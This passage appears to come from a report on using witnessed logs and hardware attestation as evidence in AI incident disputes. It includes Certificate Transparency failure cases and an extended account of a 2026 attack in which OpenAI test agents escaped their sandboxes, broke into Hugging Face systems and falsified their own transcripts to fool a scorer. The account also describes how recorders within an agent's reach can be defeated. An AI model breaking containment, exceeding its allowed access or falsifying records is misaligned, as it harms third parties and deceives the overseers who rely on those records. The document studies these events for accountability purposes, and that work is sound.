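In October 2016, Google's log Aviator failed to include certificates within the required time. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that a few heavy users had submitted certificates faster than the log could process them, and that its protection against flooding had not activated when expected. The delay reached 26.2 hours, about two hours over the limit, but no certificates were lost.

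The Chrome team, also at Google, had to decide how to respond. Some people in the public discussion wanted leniency because they feared that a harsh rule would discourage other organisations from running logs. Matt Palmer, who was trying to raise money for independent logs, replied that potential backers already saw the system as Google's and that even the appearance of favouritism would do damage. Google eventually stopped Aviator from accepting new certificates. *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* explains that Chrome would continue to honour existing promises, but would immediately disqualify Aviator if any certificate was missing from the final checkpoint.

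A more serious failure followed on February 28, 2017, at a log run by the security company Venafi. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, published two checkpoints signed nine minutes apart, for 90,161 and 90,167 entries, that no valid consistency proof could link. Venafi's account in the same discussion traced them to an outage at Amazon:

- At 17:38 GMT the log's backups began to fail, while the log itself kept growing.
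- At 18:55 Amazon's system shut down the machine that ran the log.
- At 22:22 a replacement machine loaded the last successful backup, which lacked the newest entries, and a minute later the log published a checkpoint for this incorrect history.
- At 22:25 Venafi noticed and stopped the machine.
- At 22:32 it published a correct checkpoint.

The incorrect history was public for about two minutes and reached nine monitors.

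Laurie opposed removing the log. Every certificate in the incorrect history also appeared in the correct one, but in a different position, so nothing had been hidden. Ayer argued that Venafi's conduct was indistinguishable from that of a malicious log, which could also blame a technical fault if caught. On March 13, before Chrome had announced a decision, a second backup failure made the log sign a checkpoint for an empty tree. The next day, *Upcoming Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2017) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new promises from the log. Chrome had already removed a log in 2016 because its operator, Izenpe, had used the same key for a test version (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*).

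In the third case, on June 30, 2021, a monitor that Ayer runs downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the log's checkpoint. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to a single entry. Ayer computed the entry's correct hash, flipped its bits one at a time and found that changing one of them reproduced the value in the tree. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required either finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash or signing a second, conflicting checkpoint for the same size. Yeti 2022 stopped accepting certificates, but web users noticed nothing because their certificates also contained promises from other logs.

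Outside monitors caught the faults in the Venafi and Yeti logs. Both faults turned out to be accidents, but the mismatch alone could not show that. People had to rely partly on the operator's explanation in Venafi's case, while the evidence for Yeti was that a one-bit change accounted for the entire mismatch. Chrome's current rules treat accidental and deliberate violations as equally severe because Chrome cannot tell them apart.

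Chrome can do this because websites can switch to another log, but an AI company's log from the day of an incident can't be replaced. If a regulator treated every mismatch as proof of guilt, a company with a faulty disk would lose its defence, but accepting every technical excuse would let a dishonest company explain away any mismatch. Companies could reduce the problem by recording each event in two logs from the start, on separate machines and with separate keys, so that an accident in one would leave the other intact.

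### The public witness network in 2026

The software for witnessing is ready and easy to use. Valsorda describes the Witness Network, a public project that maintains a list of logs, which participating witnesses load automatically. A log operator joins by proposing a few lines for the list. When the keyserver has a new checkpoint, it contacts its witnesses in parallel, which adds less than a second.

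Some of the network's witnesses are not yet production services. Google's TrustFabric team offers witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before production, and is still preparing one for production. It warns against relying on the development witness, which is the one Valsorda's keyserver uses. The keyserver also uses a Geomys witness, which is a staging system. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says that bugs are fairly likely and that its monitoring does not page anyone when the service fails.

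Rudberg (2026) introduced the first production rules of Sigsum, an open-source log project, in *Named policies for Sigsum*. The rules name two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. If the parent company gave all three the same order, the rules would offer no protection.

Google's team has also placed 15 small dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, with people it trusts around the world. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* argues that this makes coercion harder, but also says that only one team's reputation backs the whole network. A sceptical foreign government may count 15 devices running one team's software as little more than one witness.

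Adoption is also slow among the logs. Sigstore, a widely used project for signing open-source software, runs a log called Rekor. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the second version has witnessing built in. But Sigstore will keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future, partly because moving to post-quantum cryptography will soon require disruptive changes anyway.

### Witnessing a secret log

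An AI company cannot publish its activity logs the way issuers publish certificates, because the transcripts contain customers' data, trade secrets and sometimes working attack methods. But it can publish cryptographic commitments to the transcripts, which are all that witnesses need.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a standard for this arrangement. The draft covers any private log of signed records, including records of AI agents' actions. The entries stay with the company, and only checkpoints leave it. A company that chooses to publish checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that every witness can see when one is late. It must also name its witnesses, and witnesses it runs itself do not count.

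As with any published root, the interval between roots limits how long the company can rewrite recent entries unnoticed. Certificate Transparency allows 24 hours for adding a certificate, which would be far too long for a dispute of this kind.

Checkpoints also reveal how fast the log is growing. Mih suggests that companies could add dummy entries to hide this if it is sensitive. But a sudden jump in entries might be useful evidence that something unusual happened, so a regulator may prefer to forbid dummy entries.

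### Finding the relevant entries

The owner of example.com can spot a forged certificate because the log is readable and the owner knows which certificates are genuine. Outsiders cannot recognise anything in a list of hashes, and even with the full transcripts, few people outside the company would know which of an agent's thousands of commands were part of its task.

One reply is selective disclosure, in which the company opens only certain entries and supplies an inclusion proof for each. But the company can choose the entries that suit it, so an investigator should ask for an unbroken range. The tree fixes each entry's position, so a company required to produce entries 40,001 to 41,000 has to hand over exactly 1,000 records that match the checkpoint. A judge or a security-cleared expert could read them in private. The public would still rely on that person's reading, but another inspector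 could later confirm that the records were the same.

A technique from Valsorda's keyserver could let victims search a secret log themselves. The keyserver's log must not reveal users' email addresses, so the server replaces each address with a hash that only it can compute but anyone can verify. Users ask for the hash of their own address and look for it in the log. An AI company could label its records of outgoing connections with similar hashes of the destination's domain name. After a break-in, Hugging Face could request the hash of its own domain and check whether the company had logged any connections to it. This would work only if the company logged the connections, and it would not help if the weights went to a server whose owner stayed silent.

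### Who can refuse

Chrome can enforce logging because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. An AI agent's command takes effect whether or not anyone logs it, so to enforce logging, somebody would have to withhold something else that the company needs.

A regulator could permit a company to run the most capable models only if its log checkpoints arrive on time. An insurer could decline to cover an incident if the company had no witnessed log for the period. Courts could give little weight to a denial that rests on an unwitnessed log. These measures would encourage companies to keep logs, but none would block an individual unlogged action the way a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. The nearest equivalent would be a gateway between an agent and its tools that runs a command only after the log has confirmed the entry. The company would control that gateway too, so outsiders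 would need some assurance that it was in use.

The enforcer may also have a conflict of interest, as Google did in the Aviator case, where it both ran the log and decided the penalty. After an alleged escape, a government might seek emergency powers while its own regulator judged whether the company's records counted. An insurer would gain no powers, but it would save money by rejecting a claim. The rules for accepting a log should probably be public before any incident and not depend on one body's judgement.

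### What a witness's signature means

Witnesses confirm that a log's history is consistent, not that it is true or complete, so false and missing entries are as much of a problem as in any other tamper-evident log. According to transparency.dev, a witness cannot tell whether firmware is legitimate, even when the firmware log is public. Mih adds that witnessing cannot show whether the company keeps a second log.

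The signatures are stronger evidence against entries invented later, whoever invents them. Suppose officials take over the company and its signing key in October and fabricate an entry about an agent copying the weights in March. They can add that entry to the end of the log, and the witnesses will sign the result because the log has only grown. They cannot place it among the March entries without contradicting checkpoints that the witnesses signed at the time. The company likewise cannot remove a genuine March entry without contradicting those checkpoints.

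That protection depends on who can give the witnesses orders. Governments may be able to compel witnesses in their own territory, so a log for international disputes would need witnesses in several countries. If there are seven witnesses and five must sign, a government that controls three can help a log present two conflicting histories. It can also block every new checkpoint by having its witnesses refuse to sign, since only four signatures would remain. So no government should control more than two of the seven, and the same limit should apply to witnesses that share a parent company or run software from the same team.

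## What the records showed in the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies have published long accounts, and outside investigators read many of the agents' transcripts. The attack is probably the best-documented case of AI agents acting beyond their instructions. It is also a hard test for the records because some of the agents tampered with them.

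### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. An agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of data hidden behind the software's defences. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with other agents. But all of them could install software through a shared package store, Artifactory.

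According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory folder names. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used this message board between July 8 and 13, about 700 of which joined the attack.

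Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

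On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Over the next three days agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion only on July 20 and announced this the next day.

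### What the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between July 30 and August 16. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning;
- about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which it had collected on July 20;
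- conversations with nine of its researchers;
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the material.

The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.

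Most of the 1.2 million entries are pieces of about 6,000 files that agents had cut up to fit into folder names. About 63,000 are ordinary messages, so the total overstates how much the agents wrote to each other. The transcripts contain more text than the entries. Many run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so three people could not read them in six days.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading. It used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious errors. One analysing agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis also did not make clear that an agent in the attack had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Wijk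 and colleagues noticed no instance of the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

An inquiry of this size will probably always need AI to read the records. A court or regulator could reduce the risk by having a different company's model repeat the analysis and checking a random sample of the findings by hand.

### Measuring what was missing

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection had left out, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the author of only three of these.

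OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied a new set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the old one. The new set came from a text search for the message board's address, so OpenAI staff did not have to judge which transcripts were relevant.

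The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact command that posted the message in 93 cases, the likely author but not the command in six, and neither in one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it.

A sample of 100 supports the first estimate fairly well. If the true share were 95%, there would be about a 4% chance of finding at most one message without an author in a sample this size. The second estimate is less certain, because 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

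Some of the activity is missing because OpenAI's system reset containers, the isolated environments in which the agents' commands run. Each reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. One agent reasoned about messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate, by a separate method, that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stop early.

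Outsiders could use the same test on any company that says its records are complete, if there is a second record of the same events. Here the second record covered only what agents posted on the main board, so the sample could not include agents that acted without posting. Some agents also exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. Because OpenAI supplied both records, the match between them is little help in detecting anything it might have withheld from both.

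A routine repair removed earlier evidence. Heavy traffic from the agents had brought Artifactory down on July 4, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy two days later. The switch cleared an older message board, whose importance the people leading the response had not recognised. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the old system's storage, so the older messages may still exist.

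### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for any single action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times within the limits of the investigation, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had run a command that prints the date, and spread the actions in between evenly:

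```
time of action = t1 + (steps since t1 / steps from t1 to t2) × (t2 - t1)
```

Here t1 and t2 are two known times. If an agent saw the time 10:00 and saw 10:10 twenty steps later, an action five steps after the first reading gets the time 10:02:30.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Errors were more likely near the start or end of a transcript, where known times were scarce, and the test did not measure accuracy well there. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

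This is accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on July 11, but perhaps not to show which of two agents acted first. One act of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators suspect an error in the order or timing of the transcript. The method also relies on the output that commands returned to the agents, and some agents had learned to falsify that output.

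### Commands that did not run as recorded

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to make those transcripts misleading. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain commands or results that agents falsified. A recorded command could differ from the one the computer ran, and a recorded result could be invented. In one transcript, the agent appears to tell the computer to print the word "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately.

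All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases they already knew about. A larger or subtler falsification would have been designed to be harder to find. The investigators think it unlikely that agents went from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving any intermediate attempts, but they do not rule it out.

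The agents left evidence in two other places. Their preparations were visible in the transcripts, and they often described the plan explicitly in their reasoning, which they seem not to have tried to disguise. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motive, but a person reading the transcript would have seen the same false entry as the scorer.

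OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding. It acknowledges that agents tried to manipulate the record of their commands, but states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say the altered results appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one behind those transcripts. Comparing the two logs would then reveal every falsified command, and OpenAI could settle the matter by having someone outside the company do it. Nobody has published such a comparison.

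The agents had a similar problem, since any of them could post to the board under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began digitally signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Only an agent's own first message tied its key to its name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

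### Where the record has to be made

A hash chain protects whatever the log receives, so it would not have exposed the false entries. It would have given the investigators strong proof that "SPOOFTEST" was the recorded result, but no proof of what the computer had done.

For this reason, the recorder has to be out of the agent's reach, which kept growing in this incident. On July 9, according to OpenAI, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others) around its sandbox. From then on, nobody could fully trust a recorder inside that virtual machine. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a whole cluster of OpenAI's computers. A recorder elsewhere in the cluster might have been safe until then.

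A company could instead record each action in more than one place. The service that runs the model can log each command the model requests, and a network gateway outside the agent's virtual machine can log the resulting traffic. If the transcript shows a harmless test but the gateway log shows an upload to Hugging Face, investigators know that something is wrong with one of them. The service and the gateway would immediately send each entry to a separate logging server that only accepts additions and shares no passwords or keys with the research systems. An agent could still attack that server, but it would have to do so before the entry arrived or before the next checkpoint left the company.

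OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory login, and on June 26 agents used it to gain administrator access. If the logging server had accepted that login, the record would have been exposed too.

Hash chains and outside witnesses would have helped show whether anyone changed the records afterwards. Some agents altered logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI's transcripts came from another source. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent successfully edited the main record after the event. They could not rule it out, partly because agents reached more of OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, outside the period the researchers examined.

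The same doubt applies to the message board. By July 19, a day before OpenAI collected the 1.2 million entries, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. The investigators saw failed attempts to delete or edit messages but no successful ones. They consider it unlikely that agents changed the collection in any important way. If OpenAI had sent a root of the board's contents to outside witnesses every hour, the investigators could have checked for changes instead of estimating how likely they were. A root of the transcripts from July 20 would also have let them confirm that OpenAI had changed nothing before their first visit. As it was, OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign to the contrary.

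### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the METR and Redwood investigation independent. OpenAI chose the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. OpenAI proposed one of these, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

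The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in their private report. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

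Critics of these terms argued that a company with this much control over the text should not be able to call the result independent. They pointed out that the investigators' access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and that the agents' activity began before the chosen period and continued after it. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents began cooperating. Others praised the work and blamed OpenAI for the conditions. Some wanted a body with legal powers, like the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

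Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about incentives. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. In their favour, they identified gaps in the data in their drafts, which led OpenAI to invite them back twice and hand over more. They also disclose, in the report on METR's site, that Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so the two organisations named should not be counted as having made separate inquiries.

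METR had published its standard for a full investigation before the work began. The entries below compare the access METR asked for, as The Decoder summarises it, with what the investigators received.

| Access on METR's list | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, mainly as an analysis tool |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps |
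| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

The first gap matters most for judging intent, because without the research model, outsiders could not run restart experiments like those Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI had a sensible security reason to restrict access to the model, but giving investigators a supervised copy might have allowed these experiments while keeping the model secure.

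The redactions matter less for the main findings than the critics' language suggests, because OpenAI gains little from the published conclusions that 700 of its agents attacked another company and that some falsified their records. The terms matter more for what is missing, such as any outside judgement on whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

### Which facts have two sources

The three long reports on the attack overlap, so they are not three independent sources. OpenAI says that METR and Redwood's work informed its own analysis, and both analyses rest on data from OpenAI's systems. The third report is from Hugging Face, the target of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that it contains lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose. But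 OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's report, according to Fortune (2026).

The strongest confirmation dates from before the companies began working together on their accounts of the attack. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. It is very unlikely that all these matches were coincidences. The description of the exchange comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face could have contradicted it.

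Set against the six parts of a claim about an AI incident, the two sides' evidence looks like this:

| Part of the claim | Hugging Face's side | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| An event happened | Intrusion disclosed on July 16 | Transcripts and message board |
| When | Access cut off on July 13 | Transcripts in which agents lose access that day |
| Which model | Address of an OpenAI server | About 95% research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
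| Weights left | – | Not among the investigators' seven questions |
| A person instructed it | – | Task instructions and agents' reasoning |
| It continues | Attack over on July 13 | Agents active in OpenAI's own network until July 19 |

The first two parts have two largely independent sources. Hugging Face's evidence correctly points to OpenAI but doesn't identify the model. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysts counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, but the public depends on OpenAI to know which model performed them.

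The evidence about human instructions also comes from one side. The investigators learned that each agent was instructed to use only one specified weakness, and they found that agents had acknowledged the attack went beyond this. Agents on the board also took assignments from other agents. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders cannot check the wording. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that a person ordered the attack.

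The last part of the claim is the most worrying for a government considering emergency powers. Anyone relying on Hugging Face's records on July 16 would have had reason to think the danger had passed three days earlier, but agents were still moving through OpenAI's infrastructure without OpenAI's knowledge. After OpenAI discovered this, staff reported by July 23 that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and stopped one more version from the same family.

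Public statements about the incident changed too. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later disclosed the limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that its next model, Astra, was not involved. It argues that such corrections are healthy when dated and harmful when made silently. A company could guard against suspicion of silent changes by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each version of its statement.

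### Agreed actions, disputed meaning

OpenAI and the investigators read many of the same transcripts but describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal the tasks' solutions. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

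The difference matters because stealing answers is cheating on a test, while studying the scorer in order to fool it is an attempt to defeat a form of oversight. OpenAI's shorter public account comes closer to the investigators' view, since it says that many agents already had the correct flag and kept attacking because of the check they imagined.

The same limit applies to the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, though their records are much less in doubt. The transcripts establish that in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository after being told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. It still changed its judgement from operational failure to recklessness, although the recorded actions were the same.

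A log can therefore show that an agent entered a real company's system and that it had seen signs that the system was real. Whether the agent "knew" this depends partly on how "knew" is defined, which a better log can't settle. Officials who want to rely on such a case should describe the conduct and the instructions before the motive.

### What California asks a court to decide

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court will therefore have to consider what OpenAI could have foreseen and whether its safeguards were adequate, as well as what the agents did. The METR and Redwood report will be of limited help because it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards.

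OpenAI's own technical report contains several facts that bear on foreseeability:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory.
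- On July 7, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

California can argue that these were warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not yet recognise the message board or its significance, but concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signals. It reports that its production set-up can reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. California might cite this as proof that better protection was available. OpenAI could reply that it had to switch off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

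To decide this, the court would need alerts, internal messages and notes of who approved the restart on July 7. People wrote most of these records, and an agent's transcript cannot replace them. If OpenAI kept them in ordinary systems that an administrator can edit, the court will face the same questions about completeness and later changes that the investigators faced with the agents.

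## Remote attestation: hardware that vouches for what ran

OpenAI's transcripts show which model attacked Hugging Face only if the software that wrote them was accurate. Remote attestation adds evidence from the hardware, which signs a record of the loaded software with a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If the owner loads different software, the record changes.

### One attestation from start to end

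Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip. While the machine runs, software can add to the chip's main registers but cannot set them to a value of its choice. When someone switches the server on, each component hashes the next one before running it, a procedure known as measured boot. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the program that runs the model. Each of these hashes is a measurement, and the chip extends a register with it:

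```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

PCR stands for platform configuration register. H and || mean the same as in the hash chain of a log. For a server with three components, the register takes these values:

```
at power-on               P0 = 0
after the boot loader     P1 = H(P0 || H(boot loader))
after the system          P2 = H(P1 || H(operating system))
after the model program   P3 = H(P2 || H(model program))
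```

If the company installs a modified operating system, P2 and P3 both change. The modified system cannot hide this, because the boot loader measured it before it ran. To get back to the expected P3, it would have to find a measurement that produces that value, which is infeasible. An operator can rebuild a hash chain stored in a file but not this register, because the register is inside the chip. Nothing measures the first component, so a checker has to trust it. It is part of the root of trust, along with the signing key.

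A remote check then takes five steps:

1. The checker sends the machine a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the nonce and the register values together. The result is a quote.
3. The checker verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the chipmaker.
4. It confirms that the quote contains the nonce it sent. A quote saved from before a software change would contain a different number.
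5. It compares the register values with those that the approved software should produce.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives standard names to the participants in remote attestation. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier assesses its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In a dispute over an escaped model, the company's server would be the attester, a technical institute could be the verifier, and a court or legislature would be the relying party.

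Somebody also has to supply the expected values. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) points out that this is usually the software's developer, here the AI company. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, the verifier can compute the values itself. If the software is secret, the verifier learns only that the machine is running something with the hash the company supplied. Imamura proposes compiling and testing secret software inside attested hardware, which would then sign a statement linking the hash to the test results. The working prototype only scans short Python programs for security faults.

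### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to stop an administrator from reading or altering a machine's memory after boot, which measured boot does not do. The processor encrypts part of the memory and isolates it from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's software. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine this way. The processor measures the virtual machine's contents at launch and signs a report that works like a quote.

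Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has offered confidential computing on these since its Hopper generation. Nvidia has published few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, driver code and its own experiments. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. A verifier checks five certificates leading up to Nvidia's own root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the GPU's measurements with expected values from another Nvidia service.

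The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but not the software that sends it work. A full check therefore needs a second report from an Intel or AMD processor. Gu and colleagues also found that some control data between the two chips travels unencrypted. Someone who controls the host machine might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, although their contents are protected.

Running models under this protection is only slightly slower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a 1–3% loss in throughput on a well-configured server, and a 10–13% loss for training on eight GPUs. With poor configurations, throughput fell by 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, though they say Nvidia reports a similar result. They tested a single server, so their figures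 do not cover a training run spread over thousands of machines.

### Tying the report to a model

Neither chip's standard report identifies the model. The processor measures the virtual machine at launch, but the weights usually arrive afterwards as separate files. In Imamura's solution, the program that runs the model hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash into the signed report. The verifier can believe the hash because it has already checked the program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement from November 2026, in which the expected hashes are part of the measured software and a start-up program checks the downloaded weights against them before it lets the model load.

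The hash has to cover everything that shapes the model. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes both the base model and its adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. If a company left the adapter out of the hash, it could truthfully report the approved base model while running an altered version. The system computes the hash once at start-up and repeats it in later reports, so the verifier must also be sure that the program cannot swap the weights after start-up.

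A matching hash identifies the model but does not show that anyone audited it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a way to tie an audit result to a specific model. The company loads its weights into a protected machine, and the auditor loads the test program and data. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the weights, program and data. The statement then goes into a public log. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded.

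Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, on Amazon hardware without a GPU. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They expect GPUs with confidential computing to narrow the gap considerably. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so a regulator should choose the tests in advance and require every result.

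### An audited model on a given day

Suppose a company says that its cluster of 500 servers ran only one model on March 14, and that an auditor had approved this model in February. The company cannot produce good evidence for this afterwards, since a new nonce sent in December only yields a report about December. Several things have to happen earlier:

- In February, the auditor publishes the hash of the weights, and someone other than the company records the identity of every processor and GPU in the 500 servers.
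- The verifier obtains the expected values for the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model.
- On March 14, the verifier sends nonces to every server at unpredictable times and checks the reports from both kinds of chip.
- The verifier stores the reports and enters their hashes in a witnessed log.

The nonce and the log together narrow down when the server produced each report, without relying on the company's clock. If the verifier sent a nonce at 14:00 and at 14:10 witnesses signed the checkpoint covering the report, the server must have produced the report within those ten minutes.

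Between checks, the company could restart a server with a different model. Suppose the verifier checks each server at 24 random moments during the day, and one server runs another model for two hours. Each check has a 1 in 12 chance of falling within those hours, so the chance that all 24 miss them is:

```
(11/12)^24 = about 0.12
```

If ten servers did the same, the chance of missing all of them would be less than one in a hundred million. A Trusted Platform Module's quote also includes a restart counter, so an unexplained restart of the physical machine would be visible.

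If every check succeeds and nobody has extracted a signing key, the verifier can confirm that:

- the chips are genuine and are the ones on the February list;
- the servers loaded the expected firmware and software;
- they loaded weights with the audited model's hash;
- all this was true at the moments of the checks.

The reports leave other parts of a disputed incident open:

- **Later actions.** Otsuka and colleagues note that an attested credential shows which process is running but gives no guarantee about what it will do next.
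- **Intent.** The reports contain nothing about the model's reasoning or a person's instructions.
- **Machines never enrolled.** A 501st server sends no reports, and neither would a thief's computer running stolen weights.
- **Software flaws.** An agent that exploits a fault in approved software does not change what the machine measured at launch. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took over machines that were already running, and launch reports from those machines would probably still have matched.

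Linux can reduce the last problem by measuring files as it opens them and adding the results to a protected register. That would expose some programs an intruder installed later, but not code that existed only in memory. Attestation reports also don't give a chip's location, although location checks use the same kind of attested identity.

### Joining attestation to records of actions

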